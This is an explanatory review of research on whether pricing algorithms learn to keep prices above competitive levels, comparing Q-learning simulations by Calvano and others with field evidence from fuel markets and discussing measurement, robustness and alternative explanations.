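# Do deployed pricing algorithms learn to coordinate? Field evidence compared with simulated markets

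## What coordination between sellers is and how it is measured

A pricing algorithm is a program that uses data such as costs, demand and rivals' prices to set or recommend a seller's price. Airlines and hotels have used such programs for decades, and online shops and fuel stations adopted them later. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) cites a count from 2015 in which more than a third of the vendors of some 1,600 best-selling items on Amazon had automated their pricing. Economists and competition authorities worry that when several competitors use these programs, prices will stay high without any agreement between them. This happens often in simulations, but it is harder to establish whether it also happens when programs set real prices. The answer matters to anyone who hopes to use simulations to forecast how interacting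 AI agents will behave once companies deploy them.

If two fuel stations on the same road each install pricing software and both earn a larger margin a year later (the retail price minus the wholesale cost, usually given in cents per litre), the programs may have learned to coordinate. But the software may instead have become better at spotting the hours when drivers are willing to pay more, or a third station nearby may have closed. To tell these explanations apart, we need a benchmark for what the stations would charge without coordination, and a definition of coordination that requires more than high prices.

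### The competitive price and the monopoly price

The competitive price is the one at which no seller could earn more in a single round by changing its own price while the others keep theirs. Game theorists call this the one-round Nash equilibrium. Friberg (2024) gives an example in *Algoritmisk prissättning på drivmedelsmarknader*, a review for the Swedish Competition Authority. Two firms with no costs sell similar but not identical goods. Each firm sells 12 units, minus two for every krona of its own price, plus one for every krona of its rival's price. If its rival charges p, a firm earns the most by charging (12 + p)/4. This holds for both firms only when each charges 4 kronor, and each then sells 8 units and earns 32 kronor.

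The monopoly price is the price that maximises the sellers' combined profit. With the same demand, it is 6 kronor, at which each firm sells 6 units and earns 36 kronor. Both firms would prefer this outcome, but neither can sustain that price alone. If one firm charges 6, the other does best by charging 4.50, which earns it 40.50 while the first firm earns 27.

A competitive price can be well above cost. The firms in the example have no costs but still charge 4, because some customers prefer one product and will not switch for a small saving. In the main simulated market of Calvano and colleagues, the competitive price is about 47 percent above cost, and the monopoly price is roughly twice as far above it. A wide margin at a fuel station is therefore weak evidence of coordination, since it may only mean that the next station is far away.

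### Coordination is more than a high price

Sellers coordinate when they hold prices above the competitive level by making their own pricing depend on what their rivals do. Economists call this tacit collusion when it happens without any agreement or communication. In *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents*, Harrington (2019) defines collusion as firms using strategies that reward a rival for keeping its price up and punish it for cutting, and most later work follows this definition. High prices are a result of these strategies, but they can also occur without collusion. Harrington gives the example of a government that imposes a minimum price above the competitive level, which makes every firm charge more even though none is colluding.

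Plain error can have the same effect. A program that estimates demand while ignoring competitors will underestimate how readily customers leave, so it will charge too much. Calvano and colleagues call this "collusion by mistake" and consider it a lesser worry for competition authorities, since a firm would soon drop software that grossly failed to maximise its profit. That is probably right when one seller errs alone, but it is less convincing when both err together, because both then earn more than they did at the competitive price, and a manager who compares this year's profit with last year's has no reason to complain. Researchers still disagree about which description fits the simulated markets. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) attributes some high simulated prices to learned tit-for-tat, in which a seller copies its rival's last move, and others to statistical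 mistakes. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) treats as unresolved whether such prices reflect coordination or are a by-product of how the programs experiment.

Prices can also rise because one seller reacts faster than the other. Suppose that in Friberg's market only one firm has software, which instantly sets the most profitable price given what the other firm charges. The slower firm knows that its rival will raise its price too, so a price increase loses it fewer customers than before. It raises its price to about 4.3 kronor, and the faster firm settles at about 4.1. Both earn more than 32. Only the faster firm reacts to the other's price, and neither punishes a price cut, so this is not coordination in Harrington's sense. The law article *Dynamic Pricing Algorithms Consumer Harm and Regulatory Response* (2022) builds its case on this possibility that a single firm with a superior algorithm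 can start a price rise in a market without collusion.

How rivals respond to a price cut would distinguish coordination from all of these. The test in *Algorithms and Competition* (2019), a joint study by France's Autorité de la concurrence and Germany's Bundeskartellamt, is whether rivals punish a firm that lowers its price and whether the punishment costs that firm more than it gained from the cut.

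### When coordination can last

The standard model treats pricing as a repeated game between the same firms. With two firms, each earns ΠC per period while both keep the high price, ΠD in the one period when it undercuts its rival, and ΠN per period at the competitive price. Normally, ΠD > ΠC > ΠN. If both firms follow a grim trigger strategy, they respond to any price cut by returning to the competitive price for good.

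How much a firm cares about later profit enters through the discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1 that gives the value today of one unit of profit in the next period. Keeping the high price for ever is worth ΠC/(1 − δ). Cutting the price is worth ΠD now and ΠN in every later period, which comes to ΠD + δΠN/(1 − δ). The firm keeps the high price if the first sum is at least as large as the second, and rearranging gives the condition

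δ ≥ (ΠD − ΠC) / (ΠD − ΠN).

The numerator is the one-off gain from cutting the price, and the denominator is the difference between the profit in the period of the cut and the profit per period under punishment. Friberg sets ΠD = 5, ΠC = 3 and ΠN = 1, so the threshold is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5. With a discount factor of 0.6, keeping the price up is worth 7.5 and cutting it is worth 6.5, so coordination holds. With a discount factor of 0.4, keeping the price up is worth 5 and cutting it is worth about 5.7, so the firm cuts its price.

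If the rival responds sooner, the firm that cuts its price has less time to sell to the rival's customers, and ΠD falls, say from 5 to 4. The threshold drops to (4 − 3)/(4 − 1), or one third, so a less patient firm will keep the high price. Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003), in *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, a report for the European Commission, derive the same effect from how long prices stay fixed. For two firms that sell identical products and set prices for T periods at a time, the threshold is 0.5 raised to the power 1/T. If a period is a day, firms that reprice daily need a daily discount factor of 0.5, while firms that reprice weekly need about 0.91.

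This argument does not require a program to learn. A fixed instruction to match any price cut within minutes would be enough, provided the software has access to rivals' prices. Friberg notes that a program's advantage over a human price-setter is greatest where it can read those prices automatically, as on Amazon or in countries such as Germany and Australia that require fuel stations to report them.

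The condition is also a weak predictor of coordination. At ordinary interest rates a daily discount factor is very close to 1, so most firms that meet every day would easily pass the test, yet many of them compete. The model shows that coordination could last if it began. Ivaldi and colleagues concede that theory is little help in predicting whether an industry will reach a coordinated outcome, or which one, since the competitive price also remains an equilibrium. The threshold itself depends on other features of the market. With n identical firms it is 1 − 1/n, or 0.5 for two firms and 0.67 for three, because each firm has a smaller share to protect and more customers to take as the number of firms grows. Easy entry by new sellers raises it further. The Autorité de la concurrence and the Bundeskartellamt reviewed eight such features and concluded that the overall effect of algorithms on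 the stability of collusion is uncertain in advance and depends on the market.

### Profit gain

Simulation studies need a scale on which to compare markets with different costs and demand. Calvano and colleagues use the profit gain:

profit gain = (observed profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit).

All three are average profits per firm. The profit gain is 0 at the competitive level and 1 at the monopoly level. In the Swedish example, the competitive profit is 32 and the monopoly profit is 36. If both firms charge 5 kronor, each sells 7 units and earns 35, so the profit gain is (35 − 32)/(36 − 32) = 0.75.

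The price of 5 is only halfway between 4 and 6, but the sellers earn three quarters of the extra profit because profit changes little as the price nears the monopoly level. The profit gain can therefore be high even when prices are well below that level. It also measures only the outcome, so two sellers who overcharge by mistake can score 0.75 as easily as two who punish each other's price cuts.

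### Learning programs, fixed rules and shared providers

The pricing software sellers use differs in ways that change what a price rise would mean, but studies often treat "algorithmic pricing" as one thing.

A learning algorithm tries out prices, records the profit and changes its pricing policy to favour the prices that earned more. The simulations mostly use Q-learning, a simple method of this type. A rule-based algorithm follows instructions that a person wrote, such as staying five öre below the nearest competitor. Its prices may change many times a day as rivals' prices change, but the formula stays the same until somebody edits it. If two rule-based programs keep prices high, they do so because of the rules people chose, whether or not they foresaw the effect, rather than because the programs learned to.

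A common provider is one software company that sets or recommends prices for several competing firms. Clark and Ershov (2023), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, illustrate the concern about such providers with a wheel in which the provider is the hub and the competitors that adopt its software are the spokes. Autorité de la concurrence and Bundeskartellamt say prices could align because the competitors run the same or related code, or because the provider draws on a common pool of their data. In Friberg's extreme case, two rivals send their costs to the same provider, which returns the monopoly price to both without any program having to learn by trial and error.

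These descriptions can overlap because a common provider may sell either learning or rule-based software. Firms rarely disclose which they use, and a researcher who sees only prices may be unable to tell.

### Estimating the effect of adoption

Even the plain question of whether software raised a station's margin takes some care. Suppose that station A adopts software on 1 July, and that its average margin goes from 8 cents per litre in the first half of the year to 11 in the second. Some of those 3 cents may have come anyway, for instance because wholesale costs fell in the autumn and pump prices lagged behind. So a researcher looks for station B, in a similar town, which kept setting prices by hand. Its margin went from 8 to 9.5 cents over the same months. Difference-in-differences compares the change among adopters with the change among non-adopters: 3 minus 1.5 leaves 1.5 cents as the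 estimated effect of adoption. (A real study does this with hundreds or thousands of stations.)

The estimate rests on the assumption that A's margin would have moved as B's did if A had not adopted. B's location in another town also matters. If B were across the road from A and the two were coordinating, B's margin would rise too, and the subtraction would remove part of the effect the researcher is looking for.

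A harder problem is that stations do not adopt software at random. A's owner may have bought it because a competitor had just closed, leaving more to gain from careful pricing. The closure would have raised A's margin even without software, but the comparison attributes the whole difference to the software. Researchers can address this with an instrument, which is something that changes adoption but affects margins in no other way. Suppose some chains decide at headquarters to offer the software to all their stations, for reasons unconnected with any one town. If 60 percent of stations in those chains adopt it, against 10 percent elsewhere, and the average margin across all the chains' stations rises by 1 cent more than elsewhere, dividing 1 cent by the 50-percentage-point difference in adoption gives an estimated effect of 2 cents at stations that adopt because of their chain's decision.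 The calculation fails if the same chains also renegotiated their fuel contracts or rebranded their stations that year, because those changes would also affect margins.

Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, used headquarters adoption in this way for German fuel stations. They had to infer the adoption dates from abrupt changes in how stations priced. Even a sound estimate of this sort doesn't explain why margins rose. To investigate that, researchers check where the effect appears, for example only where all the local rivals have adopted, or they use a conduct test to see whether observed prices fit firms that maximise their own profit or their joint profit.

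### What simulations and field studies can observe

In a simulation, the researcher sets the demand function and the costs, and so can calculate the competitive price exactly. Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner (2025), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion*, point out that empirical studies usually lack this information. A researcher running a simulation also has the program, and can force one seller to cut its price and watch how the other responds, then restart the market a thousand times with one setting changed. An outside economist studying the two stations on the same road can do none of this. The economist has to estimate the competitive margin or infer it from other stations, and the software belongs to a company that has no reason to publish it.

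A field study observes the programs that firms actually bought. Its data come from a market with real drivers, where a manager can overrule the software and a new station can open. A simulation includes these things only if the researcher adds them, and the researcher also has to guess which program to simulate. Calvano and colleagues acknowledge that little is known about the specific software that firms use, and Bichler and colleagues see little evidence that Q-learning, the method behind most of the simulated results, is widespread in commercial pricing.

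## Simulated sellers that learn to charge high prices

Most of the concern about learning algorithms goes back to one set of simulations by Calvano and colleagues. They put two copies of a simple learning program in the same market, let them set prices until their behaviour settled, and examined what the programs had learned. The programs had no instructions to cooperate, no description of demand, and no way to exchange messages.

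### The market

Two firms sell similar products that cost 1 per unit to make. In every round both set a price at the same moment, and each customer buys from one of them or buys nothing. Demand follows the logit formula, which economists also use to estimate demand in real industries. Firm 1 sells

q₁ = e^((2 − p₁)/μ) / (e^((2 − p₁)/μ) + e^((2 − p₂)/μ) + 1).

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two prices, 2 is an index of each product's quality, and the final 1 represents the option of buying nothing. The parameter μ, set to 0.25, measures how different customers find the products. If μ were smaller, more customers would switch to the cheaper seller. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, 2026), which rebuilt the experiment, reports a competitive price of about 1.473 and a monopoly price of about 1.925. Each firm earns about 0.223 per round at the competitive price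 and about 0.337 at the monopoly price.

The programs choose from 15 evenly spaced prices between 1.43 and 1.97. Each keeps a record of only the two prices from the previous round. There are 15 × 15 = 225 possible pairs, called states. For each state, the program stores 15 numbers, one for each price it could charge next, so its policy is a table of 3,375 entries.

### The learning rule

An entry Q(s, a) estimates the total discounted profit from charging price a in state s and then choosing the best-looking price in every later round. After each round the program updates a single entry, the one for the price it has just charged:

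new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [π + δ × max Q(s′, a′)].

Here π is the profit from the round, and s′ is the new state, the pair of prices that the two firms have just charged. max Q(s′, a′) is the highest entry in the table for that state. The discount factor δ is 0.95. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight new information gets relative to the old estimate, and is 0.15 in the main experiment.

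Suppose both firms charged 1.78 in the last round, and program 1's table has 6.50 for charging 1.66 next and 6.40 for staying at 1.78. (These table entries are made up, but the profits follow from the demand formula.) The program charges 1.66 because that entry is higher. Its rival stays at 1.78, so program 1 earns 0.352 instead of the 0.323 it would have earned at the old price. Suppose the best entry for the new state, with prices of 1.66 and 1.78, is only 6.10 because the rival has usually followed such a cut with a low price. The term in brackets is then 0.352 + 0.95 × 6.10 = 6.147, and the updated entry is 0.85 × 6.50 + 0.15 × 6.147 = 6.447.

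That is still above 6.40, so the program will undercut again the next time both firms charge 1.78. If the same thing happens twice more, the entry falls to 6.402 and then to 6.364, and the program stops undercutting. The rule contains no instruction about rivals. The profit lost to the rival's response affects the entry for the price cut only through the lower value of the state that follows.

The program has to try prices other than the one that looks best to learn about them, so in round t it ignores the table with probability ε = e^(−βt) and picks one of the 15 prices at random. With the main experiment's β of 0.000004, it chooses entirely at random at first, 67 percent of the time after 100,000 rounds, and 2 percent of the time after a million. Random choice alone updates each table entry about 20 times on average.

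Q-learning provably finds the best policy, under certain conditions, when its environment stays the same. There is no such guarantee with two programs, because each one's environment includes a rival that is also experimenting and learning. Calvano and colleagues ended a run once neither program's preferred price had changed in any state for 100,000 rounds, and nearly all runs reached that point.

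### The prices the programs reached

Calvano and colleagues repeated the experiment for 10,000 combinations of α and β, with 1,000 runs of each. The average profit gain ranged from 0.70 to 0.90, so the result does not depend on a particular choice of these settings. In the main experiment, it was 0.85. Two firms would reach that figure if both charged about 1.77, which is 20 percent above the competitive price and about two thirds of the way from there to the monopoly price. Their margin over cost would be 0.77, compared with 0.47 at the competitive price.

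The programs took about 400,000 rounds to settle when they experimented little, and several million when they experimented a lot. In 28 percent of the main runs both firms ended on the same constant price, and in 37 percent they ended on constant but different prices. In the remaining runs their prices followed a repeating cycle, usually two rounds long.

The researchers then changed one feature of the market at a time.

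| Change to the market | Average profit gain |
|---|---|
| None (two identical sellers) | 0.85 |
| Three sellers | 0.64 |
| Four sellers | 0.56 |
| One seller's unit cost is 0.5 instead of 1 | 0.76 |
| Random demand, smaller shocks | 0.80 |
| Random demand, larger shocks | 0.70 |
| 100 possible prices instead of 15 | 0.70 |
| One seller enters and leaves at random | below 0.60 |

The profit gain falls with more sellers partly because the programs learn less well. A third seller enlarges the table from 3,375 entries to about 50,000, while the amount of experimenting stays the same. When three programs experimented more, the profit gain rose to nearly 0.75. With unequal costs, the programs still kept prices up, but the less efficient firm took a disproportionate share of the extra profit. Random entry and exit weakened coordination the most. A price cut was then profitable in a sizable share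 of cases, although profits stayed well above the competitive level.

### The forced price cut

These profits could still be the result of error, so Calvano and colleagues checked what happened when coordination was impossible or could not last. Programs with no record of past prices cannot respond to a price cut, and their profit gain was only slightly above what the coarse price grid produces by itself. When the researchers lowered the discount factor to 0.35, the profit gain fell to 0.16, of which the grid could account for about 0.12. (It rose a little again at still lower discount factors, which they attribute to a side effect on the speed of learning.)

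For their main evidence, the researchers waited until both programs had settled, then forced one of them to charge, for a single round, the price that would earn the most in that round. That program then went back to its own table, while the rival followed its table throughout. In runs that had settled at 1.78, the rival cut its price by about 13 percent in the next round, to roughly 1.54, almost regardless of the size of the forced cut. The overridden program also charged a low price in that round, although its rival's last price had been high. Both prices then climbed back, in most cases within five to seven rounds. The forced cut reduced the overridden program's discounted profit by 3 to 4 percent on average and was unprofitable in more than 95 percent of cases.

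Calvano and colleagues interpret the rival's response as punishment because it makes a price cut unprofitable, as Harrington's definition of collusion requires. They also point out that after a small forced cut, both prices fell below the forced price before recovering. This would not be expected if the system were merely drifting back to its resting point. Across the different learning settings, harsher responses went with higher profit gains (a correlation of 0.76).

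Later work has weakened the view that the programs keep prices high by punishing price cuts. *On algorithmic collusion and reward–punishment schemes* (Epivent and Lambin, 2024) observed that price wars follow price increases as well as cuts. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained 1,024 new pairs of programs and confirmed that a one-round price cut loses money in 92 percent of them. But when they forced one program to raise its price to the monopoly level, the rival cut its price in 960 of the pairs. In about nine pairs out of ten, every starting state led back to the same final prices, so prices would have recovered from any disturbance.

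This does not rule out punishment, since a strategy can punish any departure from the usual price, including an increase. A further calculation by Lopes de Moraes and De Losso is a stronger objection. They held one program's table fixed and worked out the most profitable long-run plan against it. On average, that plan earned 17.5 percent more than the behaviour the other program had settled on. The gain was 10.4 percent in five pairs that they trained under the original stopping rule. So the rival's response deters a single price cut but not a better-planned departure, and prices stay high partly because the programs stopped experimenting before they found one. A real firm might find one, for instance if a manager tried a different pricing policy for a month.

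### Sellers that move in turn

Competing programs are unlikely to change their prices at the same moment. Klein (2021), in *Autonomous algorithmic collusion*, therefore had two Q-learning programs take turns, so that each sets its price after seeing the other's current price. The products are identical and cost nothing to make, all customers buy from the cheaper seller, and total demand is 1 minus the lower price. With seven possible prices from 0 to 1, each program's Q-table has only 49 entries. The monopoly price is 0.5, at which each firm earns 0.125 per round. Klein's competitive benchmark is a cycle in which the sellers undercut each other step by step until one jumps back up to a higher price, which earns each about 0.061 per round.

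After 500,000 rounds, 667 of 1,000 runs had reached profits above this benchmark, and neither program could gain by changing its strategy. In 241 of these runs, the programs charged the monopoly price. Klein compared each program's strategy with the best possible plan against its rival, so the 667 runs pass the check that nearly all the pairs of Lopes de Moraes and De Losso fail. This is probably because Klein's programs use a much smaller table and can try every entry many times. When Klein forced one program to cut its price in the 241 runs, prices spiralled down for a few rounds and then jumped back to the monopoly level, and the program that had cut its price lost money overall.

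When Klein raised the number of possible prices to 25, almost no run ended in an equilibrium. Instead, prices repeatedly fell in small steps and then rose sharply, a pattern called an Edgeworth cycle. In any given run, the same firm always raised its price and bore the cost, while its rival benefited. Average profits still exceeded the competitive benchmark. Fuel prices in many cities follow a similar pattern, so a researcher who looked only for steady high prices at fuel stations could miss this outcome. However, the cycle alone is weak evidence of coordination, because Klein's competitive benchmark is also a cycle.

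### How the learning rule affects the price

The programs in both experiments learn only from the price they actually charged. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithm Design, and Pricing* (Asker, Fershtman and Pakes, 2022) shows that learning this way can keep prices far above the competitive level even when sellers cannot coordinate. Its two programs sell identical goods that cost 2, and they cannot coordinate because they have no record of past prices and give no weight to future profit. The competitive price is 2.03 or 2.13, depending on which of two equilibria the sellers reach, and the monopoly price is 10. Over 100 runs, the median price was 8.34 and the lowest was 5.06.

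The high prices come from profit estimates that the programs never correct. Every estimate in a program's table starts between 10 and 20, above the highest profit any price can earn, so the estimate for each price falls when the program tries it, and the program moves on to another. Many estimates fall very low because the rival happened to be cheaper in that round and the program sold nothing. Eventually both programs charge the same high price in the same round, split the market, and earn more than their estimates for any other price, so they stay there. In one run both stopped at 8.89, which earns each about 3.4 per round. Charging one step less would have earned a program nearly 6.8, but its estimate for that price was still low, and the rule does not update estimates for prices the program no longer charges.

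Asker and colleagues then let the programs update every entry after each round, using the profit that each price would have earned against the rival's actual price. All 100 runs settled at 2.13 after about 105 rounds. To do this, the programs need the demand function and the rival's price. A third version used only the fact that a higher price never sells more units, and its final prices lay between 2.03 and 3.84. Shopkeepers use that fact when they set prices, and a company that pays for pricing software would presumably want the software to do at least as well.

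The design matters less when the programs can coordinate. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2023), in *The Impact of AI Design on Pricing*, gave the programs a record of the last round's prices and a discount factor of 0.95. The median price was 10 with the original rule and 6.25 when the programs updated every entry, still far above the competitive price of at most 2.52 on the coarser grid. The number of sellers also mattered. For programs without memory that learn only from their own price, the share of runs that ended above the competitive price fell from 100 percent with two sellers to 72 percent with three and 20 percent with four.

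Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic collusion, genuine and spurious*, replied that the two sets of results differ because the programs explore differently. High starting values push a program through the available prices mechanically, whereas their own programs try prices at random and, they argue, learn genuine collusion. Asker and colleagues did add random experiments to the version without memory, for 10,000 rounds. At the highest rate of experimenting, the median price fell to 4.15, still about twice the competitive price. The original simulations ran for hundreds of thousands of rounds, so this short trial does not refute the reply. But a firm in a real market loses money on every badly chosen price, so it has good reason to stop experimenting early. Uncorrected estimates are therefore a realistic source of high prices.

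### Predictions for real markets

If programs like these set real prices, field data should show the following.

- Margins should rise where all or most of the competing sellers have adopted learning algorithms, and the rise should be largest where there are only two sellers. A seller without nearby rivals should gain nothing from coordination. If only one seller adopts and its rival follows a fixed policy, the program should simply learn the most profitable reply to that policy. Markets that mix programs and people are harder to predict: *Algorithmic and Human Collusion* (2025) reports that their outcomes vary greatly, because people choose such different strategies against the programs.

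- The rise should be gradual. In the middle of the range of settings that Calvano and colleagues tried, learning took 850,000 rounds, which is 97 years at one price change an hour and about 8 years at one every five minutes. *Artificial Collusion*, a detailed analysis of Q-learning, concludes that it learns collusive equilibria only on timescales that are irrelevant to the firm. Profits do start to rise well before learning is complete, and firms can train their programs in simulations first. Such training carries over only in part. When Calvano and colleagues paired programs from different runs, the profit gain dropped from 0.85 to about 0.20, then recovered to somewhat below its old level in less than a tenth of the original learning time. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) finds that more advanced algorithms learn collusive pricing much faster in some runs. The uncorrected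 estimates that Asker and colleagues describe need only about 4,600 rounds, or half a year of hourly prices. A jump in margins within days of adoption would point to another cause, such as a fixed rule or better information about demand.

- The effect should be large. With two sellers, prices should end up about two thirds of the way from the competitive to the monopoly price, which in the market of Calvano and colleagues means a margin more than 60 percent wider. It should be smaller with three or four sellers, and where firms often enter and leave.

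- A seller that cuts its price should see its rival respond at the next opportunity with a cut of its own, whose size depends little on the first. Prices should return to their old level within about ten price changes, either gradually or in one jump, and the seller that cut first should end up worse off. If Epivent and Lambin are right, a seller that raises its price should also meet a price cut, whereas under ordinary price leadership its rivals would follow it up. Where high prices come from uncorrected estimates, a brief cut may bring no response at all.

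## Whether the simulated result survives realistic conditions

In the simulations, two identical programs compete for hundreds of thousands of rounds, changing their prices on a fixed schedule without human intervention. Real sellers have less time, use different software from one another, reprice irregularly and have managers who can switch the program off. Researchers have relaxed these assumptions one at a time, and the simulated result depends on some of them far more than on others.

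### Learning time

A program that needs a million rounds to learn would take about 274 years if it changed its price ten times a day. Even at one change every five minutes, it would take about nine and a half years. Bichler and colleagues cite a report that the average price on Amazon changed every ten minutes in 2018, a rate at which learning would take 19 years. Demand, costs and competitors would change many times before the program finished. By contrast, the rise in German fuel margins that Assad, Clark and colleagues observed began about a year after adoption, which is only 3,650 rounds at ten price changes a day.

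With the same amount of training, the programs raise prices less when they have more prices to choose from. The main simulated market has only 15 possible prices, fewer than most sellers who price in cents have. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso kept the training at two million rounds and divided the same price range more finely. On average, the programs ended up 64 percent of the way from the competitive to the monopoly price with 15 prices, 33 percent with 50, and 23 percent with 200. Too little training probably explains part of this decline, since Calvano and colleagues, who let their programs run until they settled, still found a profit gain of 0.70 with 100 prices.

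Better learning methods may need fewer rounds. *Beyond Human Intervention* (2025) reports that its more powerful programs converge quickly in a setting where earlier studies often needed hundreds of thousands of steps. But faster learning does not necessarily lead to coordination. Abada, Lambin and Tchakarov found that more advanced algorithms earned more than Q-learning without colluding, according to *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (Conjeaud, Abel and Kalogeratos, 2026).

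A firm can also train its program in a simulated market before using it to set live prices, or buy one that a software company has trained on data from many customers. A software company that serves 1,000 local markets, each with ten price changes a day, collects a million rounds of data in 100 days. But these markets have different costs and rivals, so the program learns a policy for an average market. Both approaches work only if the program can coordinate with a competitor it did not face in training.

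### Trained programs and new partners

In *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, Eschenbaum and Zahn took programs that had learned to coordinate and moved them to test markets. Coordination consistently broke down, and prices tended to return to the competitive level. When the programs resumed learning, coordination came back, but only in the market where they were learning. A later version, written with Mellgren, paired programs from training runs that differed only in their random numbers, and on average they also returned to competitive pricing. The later version attributes this to overfitting, because each program had learned to handle the particular prices its training partner charged, and a new partner charges different ones.

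Lopes de Moraes and De Losso repeated the test on a larger scale. They switched off learning in their 1,024 trained pairs and made 2,000 random matches between programs from different pairs. The original pairs had priced 67 percent of the way from the competitive to the monopoly level. The new pairs priced only 13 percent of the way, and 7.4 percent of them priced below the competitive level. Matching programs whose original pairs had settled on the same price hardly helped. Two such programs would stay at that price if they started there, but from most other starting prices they no longer returned to it.

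Most of the programs did not keep prices high even when paired with a cooperative seller. Each program faced a scripted seller that kept its price high until the first price cut and then charged the competitive price for good. Within four rounds, 77 percent of the programs had undercut it.

Calvano and colleagues' programs did recover after a change of partner because they kept learning, but Lopes de Moraes and De Losso point out that this took tens of thousands of rounds. At one price change every five minutes, 30,000 rounds take about three and a half months, while at ten a day they take more than eight years. Training in advance therefore makes the wait feasible, though still long, for a seller that reprices within minutes, but it remains impractical for a slower seller.

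Coordination can survive a change of partner in two cases. Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn found that it survived when each program's only input was its own last price, because this left the program less to overfit to. It can also survive when both firms use the same finished program. Normann, Rulié and colleagues (2025), in *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?*, trained a Q-learning program in a market with only six possible prices. The program learned a simple rule that holds the monopoly price whenever its competitor is a copy of itself. The breakdown with new partners is therefore good evidence against coordination between programs that two firms developed independently, but much weaker evidence against coordination between competitors who license the same program from a common provider.

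### High prices from simultaneous experiments

The programs in these tests had reached high prices during training, but researchers disagree about whether they were coordinating even then. *Artificial Collusion*, by Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel, examines the price pattern that Calvano and colleagues treat as punishment. According to Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, the paper shows that this pattern can also come from strategies that are neither an equilibrium nor a punishment scheme. It concludes that a proper test has to check every way in which one seller could depart from its strategy, and it does this for a market with two prices. With 15 prices and 225 states, a program has 15 to the power 225 possible strategies, far too many to check one by one.

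Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic collusion*, accept that learning programs sometimes reach high prices even in markets where coordination is impossible by design. They call this spurious collusion and use how much and in what way the programs experiment to distinguish it from genuine collusion. They still classify the collusion among their own programs as genuine. According to *Learning to Charge More* (2025), Abada and Lambin attribute such prices to imperfect exploration rather than to sophistication in the programs. Bichler and colleagues report that Abada, Lambin and Tchakarov found no collusion among Q-learning programs that experiment enough. Both groups therefore think the outcome depends on how programs experiment, but they disagree about whether any genuine collusion remains once that is taken into account.

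Price experiments alone can raise prices if two programs run them at the same time. Suppose each program in the market from Friberg's review has data only on its own prices and sales. Both start at the competitive price of 4 kronor and sell 8 units.

1. Both programs happen to try a price of 5 in the same week. Each loses two units because of its own increase and gains one because of its rival's, so it sells 7.
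2. Each program's data now show that sales fell by one unit when its price rose by one krona. It estimates that it will sell 12 units minus its own price. Had the rival stayed at 4, the increase would have cost two units.
3. Under this estimate, revenue at price p is p × (12 − p), which is highest at 6. Both programs raise their price to 6, which is the monopoly price.
4. Each sells 6 units, exactly as it had estimated, so nothing in its sales figures reveals the mistake.

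Neither program responds to the other's price, so neither would punish a price cut. Either one would discover the error only if it changed its price while the other's stayed the same. At 5 kronor against a rival at 6, it would sell 8 units instead of the 7 it had estimated, and earn 40 kronor instead of the 36 it earns now.

The programs' price experiments rarely coincide this closely. *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (Wu and Zeevi, 2026) derives the general case. Let r be the average change in the rival's price when a program's own price rises by one krona. In Friberg's market, the program estimates that it loses 2 − r units of sales for each krona it adds to its price, and two such programs settle at a price of 12 / (3 − r) kronor. The price is 4 kronor if their price changes are unrelated (r = 0), 4.80 if r is 0.5, and 6 if the two prices always move together (r = 1).

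Pricing programs can move their prices together without any plan to do so. Bichler and colleagues describe simulations by Hansen and co-authors in which two programs of another common type sometimes experimented with prices in a correlated way and ended up charging more than the competitive price. Lambin studied programs that experiment at random for a while and then stop experimenting. According to *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion* (2024), his analysis also leads to prices above the competitive level. His programs need no record of past prices, as Bichler and colleagues note, and without one they cannot punish a rival.

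Wu and Zeevi tested how robust this effect is. Their sellers face random demand, which they estimate by fitting a straight line to their own past prices and sales. In each round, they charge the price that looks best under this estimate, plus or minus a random amount. Wu and Zeevi call sellers "informed" if they include their rivals' prices in the estimate and "oblivious" if they ignore them. In their simulated market with two oblivious sellers, the competitive price is 1.56 and the monopoly price is 2.08.

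When both sellers reduced their experiments at the same rate, prices settled at a different level in each run, and most runs ended above the competitive price. The random amounts in the two sellers' experiments were independent, but as they shrank, more of the movement in prices came from the sellers' own revisions, which could move together. When one seller kept experimenting much more than the other, prices clustered around the competitive level and no run came close to the monopoly price.

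Sellers also have reasons to leave this situation. The seller that experiments most learns its true demand, while the others keep losing revenue by misjudging theirs, so each has a reason to experiment more. If all of them keep experimenting at a constant rate, r falls to 0 and prices converge to the competitive level. A seller that takes its rivals' prices into account does better still, because it learns its true demand without constant experiments. It also earns more than a competitor that ignores rivals' prices.

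Wu and Zeevi conclude that high prices of this kind require the sellers to experiment at similar rates, which they consider unlikely without explicit coordination. That seems too optimistic, since two firms that install the same product with its default settings would experiment at similar rates without discussing it. The model also leaves out coordination, because its sellers maximise only the current round's revenue. It does suggest that mistaken estimates are least likely to keep prices up in markets where software can read rivals' prices, which are also the markets where a program could react to a rival's price cut.

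### Irregular repricing and delayed information

Conjeaud and colleagues studied what happens when sellers do not change their prices at the same moment. They used the demand function of Calvano and colleagues but had each firm reprice at random times. When one firm reprices, the other does so at the same moment with probability q. At q = 1 the firms always reprice together, as in the original simulations, and at q = 0 they never do. The researchers compared three types of Q-learning program, which differ in the price data they receive: only the firm's own price, the rival's current price, or the rival's average price since the firm last changed its own.

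Programs that see no rival prices reached high prices only when they often repriced together. A version of Friberg's market in which each program can charge only 4 or 6 kronor shows why. Each program earns 36 if both charge 6, and 32 if both charge 4. If their prices differ, the cheaper one earns 40 and the other 24. While both charge 4, each program's profit estimate for that price falls towards 32. Its estimate for 6 stays where it was, say at 34, because the program updates only the estimate for the price it is using. Soon 6 has the higher estimate for both. If they reprice together, both switch to 6, earn 36 and stay there until a later experiment leads one of them back to 4. If only one can reprice, it switches alone and earns 24, so its estimate for 6 drops sharply.

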